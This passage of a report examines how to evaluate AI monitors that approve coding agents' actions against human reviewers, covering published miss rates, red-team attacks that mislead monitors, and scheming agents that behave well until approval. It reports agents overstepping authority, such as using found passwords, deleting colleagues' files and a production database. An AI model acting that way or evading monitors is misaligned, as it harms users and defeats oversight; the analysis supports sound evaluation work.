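An organisation may keep people in a smaller role, deciding cases where a human reviewer and the monitor disagree. The British arbitration study tested this process on the mammograms of 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from 22 readers settled disagreements at both centres, and at one centre they also reviewed cases that both first-stage readers had flagged.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
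|---|---|---|
| Cancers that either reader flagged | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| Final sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Final specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity was −0.7 to +3.2 points, so the process with the AI was non-inferior at the 5-point margin. But its lead fell from about 70 cancers before arbitration to only 9 afterwards.

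The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, but the other 80 were found only later, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next one. Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage, which was in spotting cancers early.

The arbitrators still had good reasons to overrule the AI. It had also flagged 3,124 healthy women whose cases went to arbitration, and the arbitrators cleared 2,307 of them, or about 25 for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. Skipping arbitration and recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have caught about 117 more cancers, but it would also have brought back about 3,860 more healthy women. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place.

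According to the study, the arbitrators may have dismissed correct flags for several reasons. They could often compare a mammogram with an earlier one, which the AI couldn't do, and an unchanged appearance may have reassured them. The AI also put more false marks on the images of these 93 women than on those of other women with cancer, and it gave no explanation or confidence score. Since about 93% of all arbitrated cases were healthy, the arbitrators had to pick out a few cancers from many false alarms.

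A human tie-break can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a monitor that catches cases humans miss. In the example with independent errors, both reviewers catch 64 of the 100 dangerous commands, and each alone catches another 16. If the person breaking ties accepts 90% of the human-only catches but only 25% of the monitor-only ones, the process stops about 82 commands, compared with 80 for either reviewer alone and 96 if every catch were accepted.

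According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code returns to manual approval if the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A user who then approves commands as readily as the paid testers did could let through actions the monitor had been blocking. The testers didn't know a monitor had flagged their commands, so a clear warning might make users more careful, but an evaluator would need to test this.

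An organisation that relies on people to break ties should test how well they do it, by planting dangerous commands that only the monitor flags and counting how many the person lets through. The person should see the monitor's reasons and learn afterwards which decisions were wrong. For irreversible actions, it may be safer to block whenever either reviewer objects. With the false alarm rates from the first example, 0.2% for the user and 1.0% for the monitor, this would stop at most 1.2% of harmless actions, a minor disruption if irreversible actions are rare.

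## Rare, new and deliberately hidden cases

All of these tests need dangerous cases, and real agent traffic contains very few. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, collecting the roughly 600 cases required by the sample-size formula means reviewing about 600,000 actions. At a minute per action, that takes 10,000 hours, and hurried reviewers would miss some of the dangerous cases.

### What a perfect score can rule out

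Suppose a monitor catches all of 300 dangerous actions. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the result makes a rate above 1% unlikely but is compatible with any lower rate. More generally, if an event never happens in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. At the stricter 2.5% error rate of most non-inferiority tests, the limit is about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 actions.

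With 1,000 dangerous actions a day, a 1% miss rate still means ten misses a day. A single miss in a test of n dangerous cases raises the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 475 cases to rule out a rate of 1%.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 dangerous actions were data leaks, the perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10% on leaks.

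For very rare events, the required sample becomes impractically large. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that self-driving cars would need millions or even billions of test miles to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites their calculation that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

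In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model's rate of harmful output is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's miss rate.

When a report of "no events" comes from live use instead of a test set, its strength as evidence also depends on how hard anyone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Similarly, a month without a reported incident is weak evidence that a monitor works if nobody was looking for incidents.

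### Enriched and synthetic test sets

Evaluators usually deal with rarity by writing synthetic cases or by enriching the test set, which means selecting a higher share of bad cases than occurs in practice. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* compared three AI models with two radiologists on chest X-rays of patients with tubes and lines in place. Only 10 of the 4,813 images showed a misplaced breathing tube, so the radiologists read a selection of 377 images that included all 10. Enrichment greatly reduced their reading, but there were still only 10 misplaced tubes to test them on, and a reader who caught all 10 could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%.

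Like seeding, enrichment can make people more alert than they are at work, which makes the comparison harder for the monitor to pass. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes the theory that readers' performance depends on the share of positive cases in the set. The readers in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* probably also experienced a "laboratory effect", because they worked outside normal practice.

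A monitor doesn't become more alert in the same way, but the mix can still affect it. If it reads the earlier part of a session, several planted dangerous actions may make the next one look more suspicious. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which would happen far more often in an enriched session than in an ordinary one. Putting each dangerous action in its own session avoids both problems and keeps the human task closer to real work.

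Synthetic cases reflect the blind spots of whoever wrote them, and if a language model wrote them, they may be easier for a monitor built on a similar model to detect.

An evaluator who knows how common each kind of danger is in real use can weight the test results to match. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) weight each test case by how common its task is in real use relative to the test, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Suppose half the dangerous actions in a test are leaks, of which the monitor catches 95%, and half are deletions, of which it catches 80%. The unweighted sensitivity is 87.5%. If only one in ten real dangers is a leak and the rest are deletions, the weighted sensitivity is 81.5%. But the real mix is hard to know when the dangers are rare, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of danger that the test left out.

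### Anthropic's error rates from March 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's monitor on three sets of actions. The intervals below follow from Anthropic's percentages and sample sizes.

| Set | Cases | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4.4% to 7.3% |
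| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |

An overeager action is one where an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found. This is the more realistic of the two dangerous sets and by far the smaller. About 9 of its 52 cases were missed, or 17%, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from one in ten to nearly one in three. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". A company that tested only on the synthetic leaks would have estimated a miss rate a third as high.

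The 52 cases can't show how many dangerous actions people miss. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. An employee who refused an action had already caught it, so if 40 of the 52 were refusals, the employees would score at least 77% on this set however careless they usually were. The set leaves out dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. Comparing the monitor with the employees on these cases would be biased against the monitor, for the same reason as scoring it against moderators' past decisions.

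The 17% may also be slightly optimistic because Anthropic used its set of overeager actions while designing the monitor, for instance to decide what information the monitor should see. A monitor usually does better on cases that guided its design than on new ones.

The monitor works in two stages. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. To reduce interruptions, Anthropic uses a second stage to recheck whatever the first one flags. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. For irreversible actions, an organisation might prefer the first stage's stricter setting, even though it would mean about 800 more interruptions per 10,000 ordinary actions.

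### OpenAI's evaluation from April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues evaluated OpenAI's Auto-review using real requests to measure how often it interrupts users and mostly synthetic ones to measure safety. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. The remaining 0.9% are not necessarily false alarms, since some of those users may have approved something dangerous.

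| Safety set | What counted as a catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | Refusing the request | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | Refusing the request | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench [Hard] | Refusing any action in the session | 96.1% |

The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because a session with several dangerous actions gives the monitor several chances to catch one. If each session had three, a monitor with a 66% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, would catch at least one in 96% of sessions. It would still let about a third of the dangerous actions through if a refusal didn't end the session.

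The 99.3% covers only three categories of prompt injection. When Trębacz and colleagues included all categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, so the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the monitor. That may be right, but it is a reason to correct the labels before a test, since leaving out whole categories afterwards makes the result look better than it was.

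The evaluation doesn't include the sizes of the safety sets. A rate of 90.3% could come from 28 catches in 31 cases, with an interval from about 75% to 97%, or from 903 in 1,000, with an interval from about 88% to 92%. The evaluation also has no human catch rate for any of the three sets, so even very large sets couldn't show that Auto-review is non-inferior to users.

### When the user's permission is unclear

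In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Test sets that concentrate on this problem produce much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's monitor on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or risks were not. Claude Code let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the monitor doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, the monitor still missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the user's authority. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload.

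*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of three products. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). Each monitor judged its own agent's actions, so the rates can't be used to rank the products. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

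But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files and the monitor approves, although the reference answer allows the agent to delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added such rules to the requests, the monitors missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and also blocked fewer authorised ones. A report of a miss rate should therefore state which rules the monitor had access to.

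Once the rules were included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 128 new runs per product, so these runs give no information about what the monitors would have missed. By the rule of three, each agent's true rate on such tasks could still be up to about 2.3%. As agents improve, they will produce too few dangerous actions to test monitors on, so evaluators will more often have to plant them.

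### What an absolute test can and cannot replace

None of these evaluations has a human group, so they are absolute tests, which compare a monitor with a fixed standard. An absolute test is enough to reject a bad monitor. If an organisation will tolerate missing at most 3% of data leaks, a monitor that misses 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic leaks fails, regardless of how human reviewers would have performed. An absolute test can also show that a monitor is good enough for a particular kind of danger, if the test set is large and realistic.

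Testing the AI alone can't show what an organisation loses by removing its human reviewers, because that depends on how many of the same cases the reviewers would have caught. Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers without recruiting any drivers, because national statistics include the human death rate. No such statistics exist for people who approve AI agents' actions.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned both to put an upper limit on the rate of liver problems and to compare that rate with other patients'. If none of the 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some of these patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups and a non-inferiority limit. Without those groups,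 they could not have told whether the drug was making liver problems more common. Similarly, an organisation whose monitor misses 10% of a hard test set cannot tell whether it is worse than human reviewers without testing them too, because nobody may be able to catch those cases.

Researchers could add people to a synthetic test, since the cases already exist. They could send a thousand synthetic leaks to a thousand people, each of whom would see one during an ordinary session, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers.

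### Dangers that nobody has seen yet

A test set can include only known kinds of danger. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 1,000 agent sessions produced 80 kinds of failure that each appeared only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 8%.

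Li and colleagues developed a stricter version that a developer can recalculate after every session without invalidating the result. They tried it on about 5,000 real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. The chance that the next session would show an unseen type started at about 15% and fell only to just under 10%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance was below 10%. New types kept appearing after thousands of sessions, although many of these failures were probably ordinary coding mistakes, and fewer would have counted as new under broader types.

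The rule of three gives a simpler check. According to *Bellman Language Models* (2026), if no new kind of decision came up in the last 150 conversations with an agent, one should come up in fewer than 2% of future conversations, with 95% confidence. The tester has to choose the 150 in advance, and the count starts again if the mix of tasks changes.

These methods count all unseen failures equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm.

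### Someone who looks for the misses

Error rates from a sample describe the average case, but an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of dangerous action, and a monitor always catches 990 of them and always misses the other 10. A random sample will put its sensitivity at about 99%, but its sensitivity is zero against an attacker who has found one of those 10 kinds and uses only that one. Repeated attempts help an attacker even if there is no kind of action that the monitor always misses. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 52%.

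Evaluators study such cases by red-teaming, in which people or AI systems search for a monitor's failures. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a two-week exercise by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. After Anthropic fixed weaknesses that Apollo found, the monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of those attacks. On these, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. This is good evidence that the fixes also work on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

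Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. The figure could also be too low for a determined attacker. The comparison used the same attacks before and after the fixes, so it doesn't show what an attacker would find by searching for new weaknesses in the improved version. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teaming found ways to mislead Auto-review, and they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees.

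The test by Trajectory Labs has a similar limitation. None of its 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Code with its monitor on. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%, but they covered only 72 different scenarios, so the upper bound could be as high as about 4%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model that wasn't part of the comparison.

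A red team's failed search is informative only if it would have succeeded against a worse monitor. Suppose a method works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt with it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results on ordinary test prompts, if the harm rate is 0.1%. A method that works equally often on both systems provides no evidence. As with other tests, a trial on a deliberately weakened monitor would show whether the red team's method can tell the two apart.

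#### A system that behaves well until approval

An agent might also hide its intent, which AI researchers call scheming. While it behaves normally, it adds no examples of scheming to the test set. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test can reveal whether an adversary is present under three conditions: the adversary leaves the system's behaviour unchanged until an evaluator approves the system, it can tell when that happens, and it then acts without further inspection. This is because the evaluator sees the same data with or without the adversary.

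A longer or stricter test doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an evaluator approves 95% of harmless systems, and approval covers 10,000 uninspected tasks. If the adversary raises the rate of harmful events from 0.1% to 1% after approval, the expected number of extra events is

10,000 × (1% − 0.1%) × 95% ≈ 86

The theorem assumes that approval is final and inspection stops, so it doesn't apply if an organisation keeps checking. One way to keep checking is to use a monitor that reviews every action, but the monitor may not detect anything wrong. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, because a scheming model could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't cover.

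### Whether people would do better

Human reviewers have many of the same weaknesses as AI monitors. A request that looks harmless to a monitor may also look harmless to a user, and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the undisguised dangerous commands. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes a test in which neither leading AI models nor people with AI help could reliably find deliberate flaws in research code.

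People should have an advantage in some cases. The user who asked for old files to be deleted knows whose files they meant, even if they never wrote it down. That knowledge would have been relevant to most of the out-of-scope actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues. But a user would still have to notice a colleague's files in a list of file names, and the study had no human group to show how often users would. People are also harder to practise against. An attacker can try thousands of variations on a private copy of a monitor, and OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review. Repeated attempts on a human reviewer, by contrast, might arouse suspicion.

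On the other hand, a monitor can read a long, obscure command in full every time, which few users will do. So attentive users would probably do better when the danger depends on something only they know, and monitors when it is hidden in technical detail. People could also be much better at catching attacks that exploit a monitor's blind spots, even if they catch less on average. None of the published red-team results can settle this, because nobody gave the same cases to human reviewers. An organisation that commissions a red team could make this comparison at little extra cost by showing people the attacks that got past the monitor and a random selection of those it stopped.

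## What human reviewers do besides catching errors

A content moderator removes harmful posts, but also hears complaints, notices when a rule produces absurd results, and has to explain decisions to a manager. A monitor that caught exactly the same posts would pass any non-inferiority test on detection, and the organisation could still lose the rest of what the moderator did. So a detection test measures only part of oversight. An evaluator can test some of the other functions too:

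| Function | What an evaluator could measure | How it fits into the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from outside the file | Catches on cases where that knowledge matters | Part of the sensitivity test |
| Authority to stop the system or change a rule | Time to halt in a drill, planted rule faults reported | Separate test, though someone must also hold the authority |
| Hearing appeals | Waiting time, share of wrong decisions reversed | Separate test with its own limit |
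| Deterrence | Number of bad cases that people submit | Live trial only |
| Independence from the system's maker | Misses on the system's own errors | Part of the sensitivity test, except for commercial ties |
| Skill kept for emergencies | Catches without the monitor's help, months later | Long trial only |
| Answering for decisions | Whether a named person has time, information and power | A requirement, with no margin |

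### Functions that an evaluator can test

Reviewers' outside knowledge affects their sensitivity, so an ordinary paired test can include it if the evaluator picks reviewers who have that knowledge. Paid testers wouldn't know, for example, that a colleague still uses a folder that looks abandoned. The evaluator could instead recruit people who review their own projects, and ask them how they knew each time they catch something the monitor missed. If the organisation could write the answer down, for example as a list of folders in use, giving the monitor that list may be cheaper than keeping the reviewer.

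Objections to a rule are harder to score, because the rule itself is often the reference standard. If a platform's nudity rule covers photographs of cancer scars, a moderator who leaves one up and objects to the rule is scored as missing a violation, while a monitor that removes it is scored as catching one. Ghanem argues that every automated check has this limit, even a mathematical proof, because it compares something with a specification and can't show that the specification is wrong. An evaluator can still plant a few flawed rules and count how many the people and the monitor report. The organisation has to give someone the authority to change a rule, and that authority doesn't depend on performance.

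Drills can test whether staff are able to stop a system. If an agent takes 30 actions a minute and staff need ten minutes to halt it, it will take about 300 more actions before it stops. Ghanem recommends a halt that works from outside the AI system, because an attacker who has compromised a model may have compromised every check that runs on it. A simple program could trigger the halt, but somebody has to choose its thresholds.

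Switching from human reviewers to an AI monitor can add a lot of work in handling appeals. At the false alarm rates in the first example, a platform would wrongly remove 2,000 of every million harmless posts with human reviewers (0.2%) and 10,000 with the monitor (1.0%). If one in ten authors of these posts appeals and each appeal takes 15 minutes, the work rises from 50 hours to 250. The evaluator should measure how many wrong removals the appeals reverse. The share of appeals that succeed is less informative because it depends on who appeals.

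Deterrence changes how many bad cases there are, so a fixed test set can't measure it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 expense claims are fraudulent and auditors catch half of them, which lets 50 through. If staff think an AI monitor is easier to fool and submit twice as many fraudulent claims, a monitor that catches 70% lets 60 through, so the company pays more false claims despite the higher catch rate. But a monitor that reads every claim may also deter more fraud than an auditor who reads one in twenty. To find out, the company could randomly assign departments to the monitor or the auditors and later investigate a sample of claims from each group.

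Ghanem proposes measuring independence with a coincident-failure ratio, which is a reviewer's miss rate on errors made by the system under review divided by the same reviewer's miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the reviewer is especially likely to miss the system's own errors. A monitor that misses 25% of the system's own errors and 10% of others has a ratio of 2.5, while people who miss 44% and 40% have a ratio of 1.1. The people are more independent, but the monitor still catches more of the system's errors. The share of the system's own errors that a reviewer catches therefore matters more than the ratio when deciding whether to replace people. A high ratio mainly indicates that testing the monitor on other errors will overstate how well it catches the system's own.

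IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that Ghanem discusses, requires independent verifiers to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. A monitor from the company that makes the agent doesn't meet this requirement, however low its error rate.

Reviewers who no longer review lose practice, and a test before the switch can't measure this loss. Ghanem suggests regularly testing how many planted faults people catch without help. The harm may be small if people only have to take over during ordinary outages of the AI monitor. With 1,000 dangerous actions a year and a monitor that is down 1% of the time, about 10 dangerous actions fall within outages, so a drop in the human catch rate from 50% to 20% adds about three misses a year. The harm could be much greater if an attacker caused the outage.

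### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text after the July 2026 amendments). This legal category includes AI for screening job applicants and many AI medical devices. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system has duties concerning these people's competence, training, authority and support, according to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight*.

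According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under the existing product laws listed in Annex I. An Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

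A non-inferiority result could not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because Article 14 requires oversight by people. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An organisation could probably let a monitor make individual decisions while people supervise it and can stop it. Tests would then help show that the supervision is effective, for instance by measuring how often supervisors notice a planted malfunction.

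The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it, so an AI monitor could not replace them even if it outperformed both. The exception is where EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

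Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on individuals, such as refusing a loan. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, summarises the current rule as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Accuracy is not one of the exceptions, so a lender whose AI made half as many mistakes as its loan officers would still need to meet one of them. If it relied on contract or consent, it would also have to let applicants contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

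The lender also can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm". *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes the article as governing decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A high acceptance rate could therefore count against an organisation. If its staff accepted all 50,000 of a system's recommendations last year, it would struggle to show that their involvement was meaningful.

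The EU may loosen this rule. Barczentewicz reports that the European Commission wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. By May 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had moved that clarification into an explanatory passage. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applied.

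Most approvals of a coding agent's commands probably fall outside both articles, because deleting a file is rarely a decision about a person and ordinary software development is not on the high-risk list. The case for having people make those approvals therefore needs a basis other than the two articles.

### Whether accountability can be delegated

When an agent destroys a customer's records, someone has to explain what happened, compensate the customer and change the process. A monitor can generate an explanation, but it can't pay damages or be fired. Ghanem adds that accountability also helps beforehand, because people make more careful choices when they expect to have to justify a deployment. On this view, error rates can't settle whether a monitor should replace human reviewers, because a person still has to answer for the mistakes that a better monitor doesn't prevent.

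The need for accountability is a strong argument for having a responsible person, but a much weaker one for having a person approve every action. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, a coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The chief executive of the company that made the agent answered for it publicly, and the company separated development data from production data and improved its ability to undo changes. This accountability didn't depend on anyone having approved the agent's action. Ghanem concludes that people must own the specification, answer for the results and be able to stop the system, and that they can do all this without approving individual actions. He also accepts that who is held responsible today is a legal choice, which a country could change.

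Naito (2026) objects in *Flow-by-Flow* that an AI check must itself be checked, and that a person who approves something because an unverified AI passed it is certifying what nobody has reviewed. This is a good reason not to rely on an untested monitor, but a sound non-inferiority test is a way to check the monitor. A manager who relies on a monitor that has passed such a test takes responsibility for choosing it and for the evidence behind that choice, much as a hospital does when it relies on a laboratory instrument.

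### Accountability in name only

Keeping human reviewers doesn't guarantee accountability either. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review can become nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system without meaningful control over it. A reviewer in that position gives the organisation someone to blame but does little to protect the people its decisions affect.

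Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. Naito counts review as real only if the total time the cases need fits within the time available. A reviewer with 400 minutes a day and 200 five-minute cases can properly review only 80 of them. In research that Naito cites, patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

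Hiring more reviewers may not prevent overload for long. In Naito's theoretical model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. The model concerns fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit work. But a company that runs its own agents can limit how many actions they send for approval.

An organisation can also test whether its reviewers change any outcomes. Ghanem suggests comparing how often they override a system with how often the system is wrong. If 2% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 200 errors to catch. Reviewers who override three recommendations have caught at most 1.5% of the errors, even if all three overrides were right:

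highest possible catch rate = number of overrides / number of wrong recommendations

A high override rate proves less, because people may be overriding correct recommendations, as the arbitrators in British breast screening sometimes did.

An override also has to take effect. The evaluator could ask a few reviewers to object to harmless planted actions, then record whether each action stopped, how long that took, and whether a manager reversed the objection. If an agent can finish deleting files before an objection reaches it, the reviewer has no power over the result. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers also justify important decisions in their own words. The evaluator could then check those justifications against the evidence.

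If these tests show that review is nominal, the organisation can give reviewers more time and power, or it can stop counting them as a safeguard. Ghanem hypothesises, without reporting an experiment, that at high volume, letting a system act within set limits and auditing a sample of its actions would catch more errors than having people approve every action. If the organisation removes the reviewers, their responsibility should pass to someone with real control, such as the manager who can change the monitor's rules or switch it off.

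### Testing a mixed arrangement

Many organisations will replace only some of their human review. Kasneci and Kasneci propose automating low-risk actions, requiring human confirmation for medium-risk ones, and adding an independent check for high-risk ones. Ghanem sorts actions by how much harm they could do, whether they can be undone, how quickly a decision is needed, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence them. Under this scheme, software could block a suspicious network address on its own if the block expires automatically, but a person would approve changes to login code.

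An organisation might test the monitor on routine actions and the people on irreversible ones, and assume that two good results make a good arrangement. That overlooks the step that sorts the actions. If the sorter sends a share r of dangerous irreversible actions to people, who catch a share p of them, and the monitor catches a share m of those the sorter wrongly leaves to it, then

share of dangerous irreversible actions stopped = r × p + (1 − r) × m

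In a hypothetical company, people used to approve every action and caught 88% of the dangerous irreversible ones. Now a sorter sends them only the actions it marks irreversible, and a monitor checks the rest. People have more time for each action and catch 95% of the dangerous ones they review, while the monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions in its own test, so both figures are above 88%. But the sorter recognises only 80% of the dangerous irreversible actions, and the monitor catches just 30% of those the sorter misses, because an action that looks easy to undo also tends to look harmless. The new arrangement stops 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82% of dangerous irreversible actions, 6 points worse than before and outside a 5-point margin.

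If the sorter recognised 95% of harmful actions, the arrangement would stop about 92% of them. But a more cautious sorter also sends reviewers more harmless actions. At five minutes each, 10,000 referrals a month take about 833 hours to review. If referrals triple and the company hires nobody, reviewers have 100 seconds for each action, and the 95% catch rate may no longer hold.

The evaluator should compare the complete old process with the complete new one, planting dangerous actions before the sorting step and counting how many take effect at the volume the organisation expects in real use. The MASAI trial tested a whole process, so its result includes any mistakes in the AI's sorting of mammograms and any change in how the radiologists worked. A trial of agent oversight could also measure how long people take to halt an agent and how many wrongly blocked actions they release. The organisation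 would need to set acceptable levels for both in advance, because a good catch rate doesn't make up for being unable to stop an agent.

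## Evidence from live use and after the switch

Tests on planted or collected cases cannot fully reproduce ordinary work. Live use adds the real mix of tasks, users with their own projects at stake, and dangers that nobody thought to test for. For example, Anthropic reports that in its own staff's sessions, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

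Such reports show that a monitor catches some real dangers, but not how many it misses or whether a person would have refused the same commands. Counts of blocked actions are no better as evidence. At the software company Gusto, the monitor refuses at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it is useful. But at the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a refusal, so Gusto's figure could arise even if none of the actions were dangerous.

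### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

A better measure is how much harm occurs under each kind of review. Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm (at least 7 on a 0–10 scale) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the monitored ones. The rate was also lower in the monitored sessions at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

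This evidence comes from real projects, unlike the controlled study of paid testers. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and 1% of the others, whoever does the checking. If 59% of manual sessions and 16% of monitored ones touched production systems, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, matching the published figures. This kind of confounding, where another difference between the groups affects the outcome, is a realistic worry because Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally. Confounding could also hide part of the monitor's benefit if the most careful users kept manual approval.

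The percentages also describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the monitored ones, there would be 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 monitored ones. Monitored sessions would have the higher overall rate of serious harm whenever the pipeline flagged them more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if a blocked attempt is itself a reason for a flag, because such sessions enlarge the flagged group without adding harm. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates. But monitored sessions also tend to run longer and so have more opportunities for harm, which makes a comparison per session less favorable to the monitor than a comparison per action.

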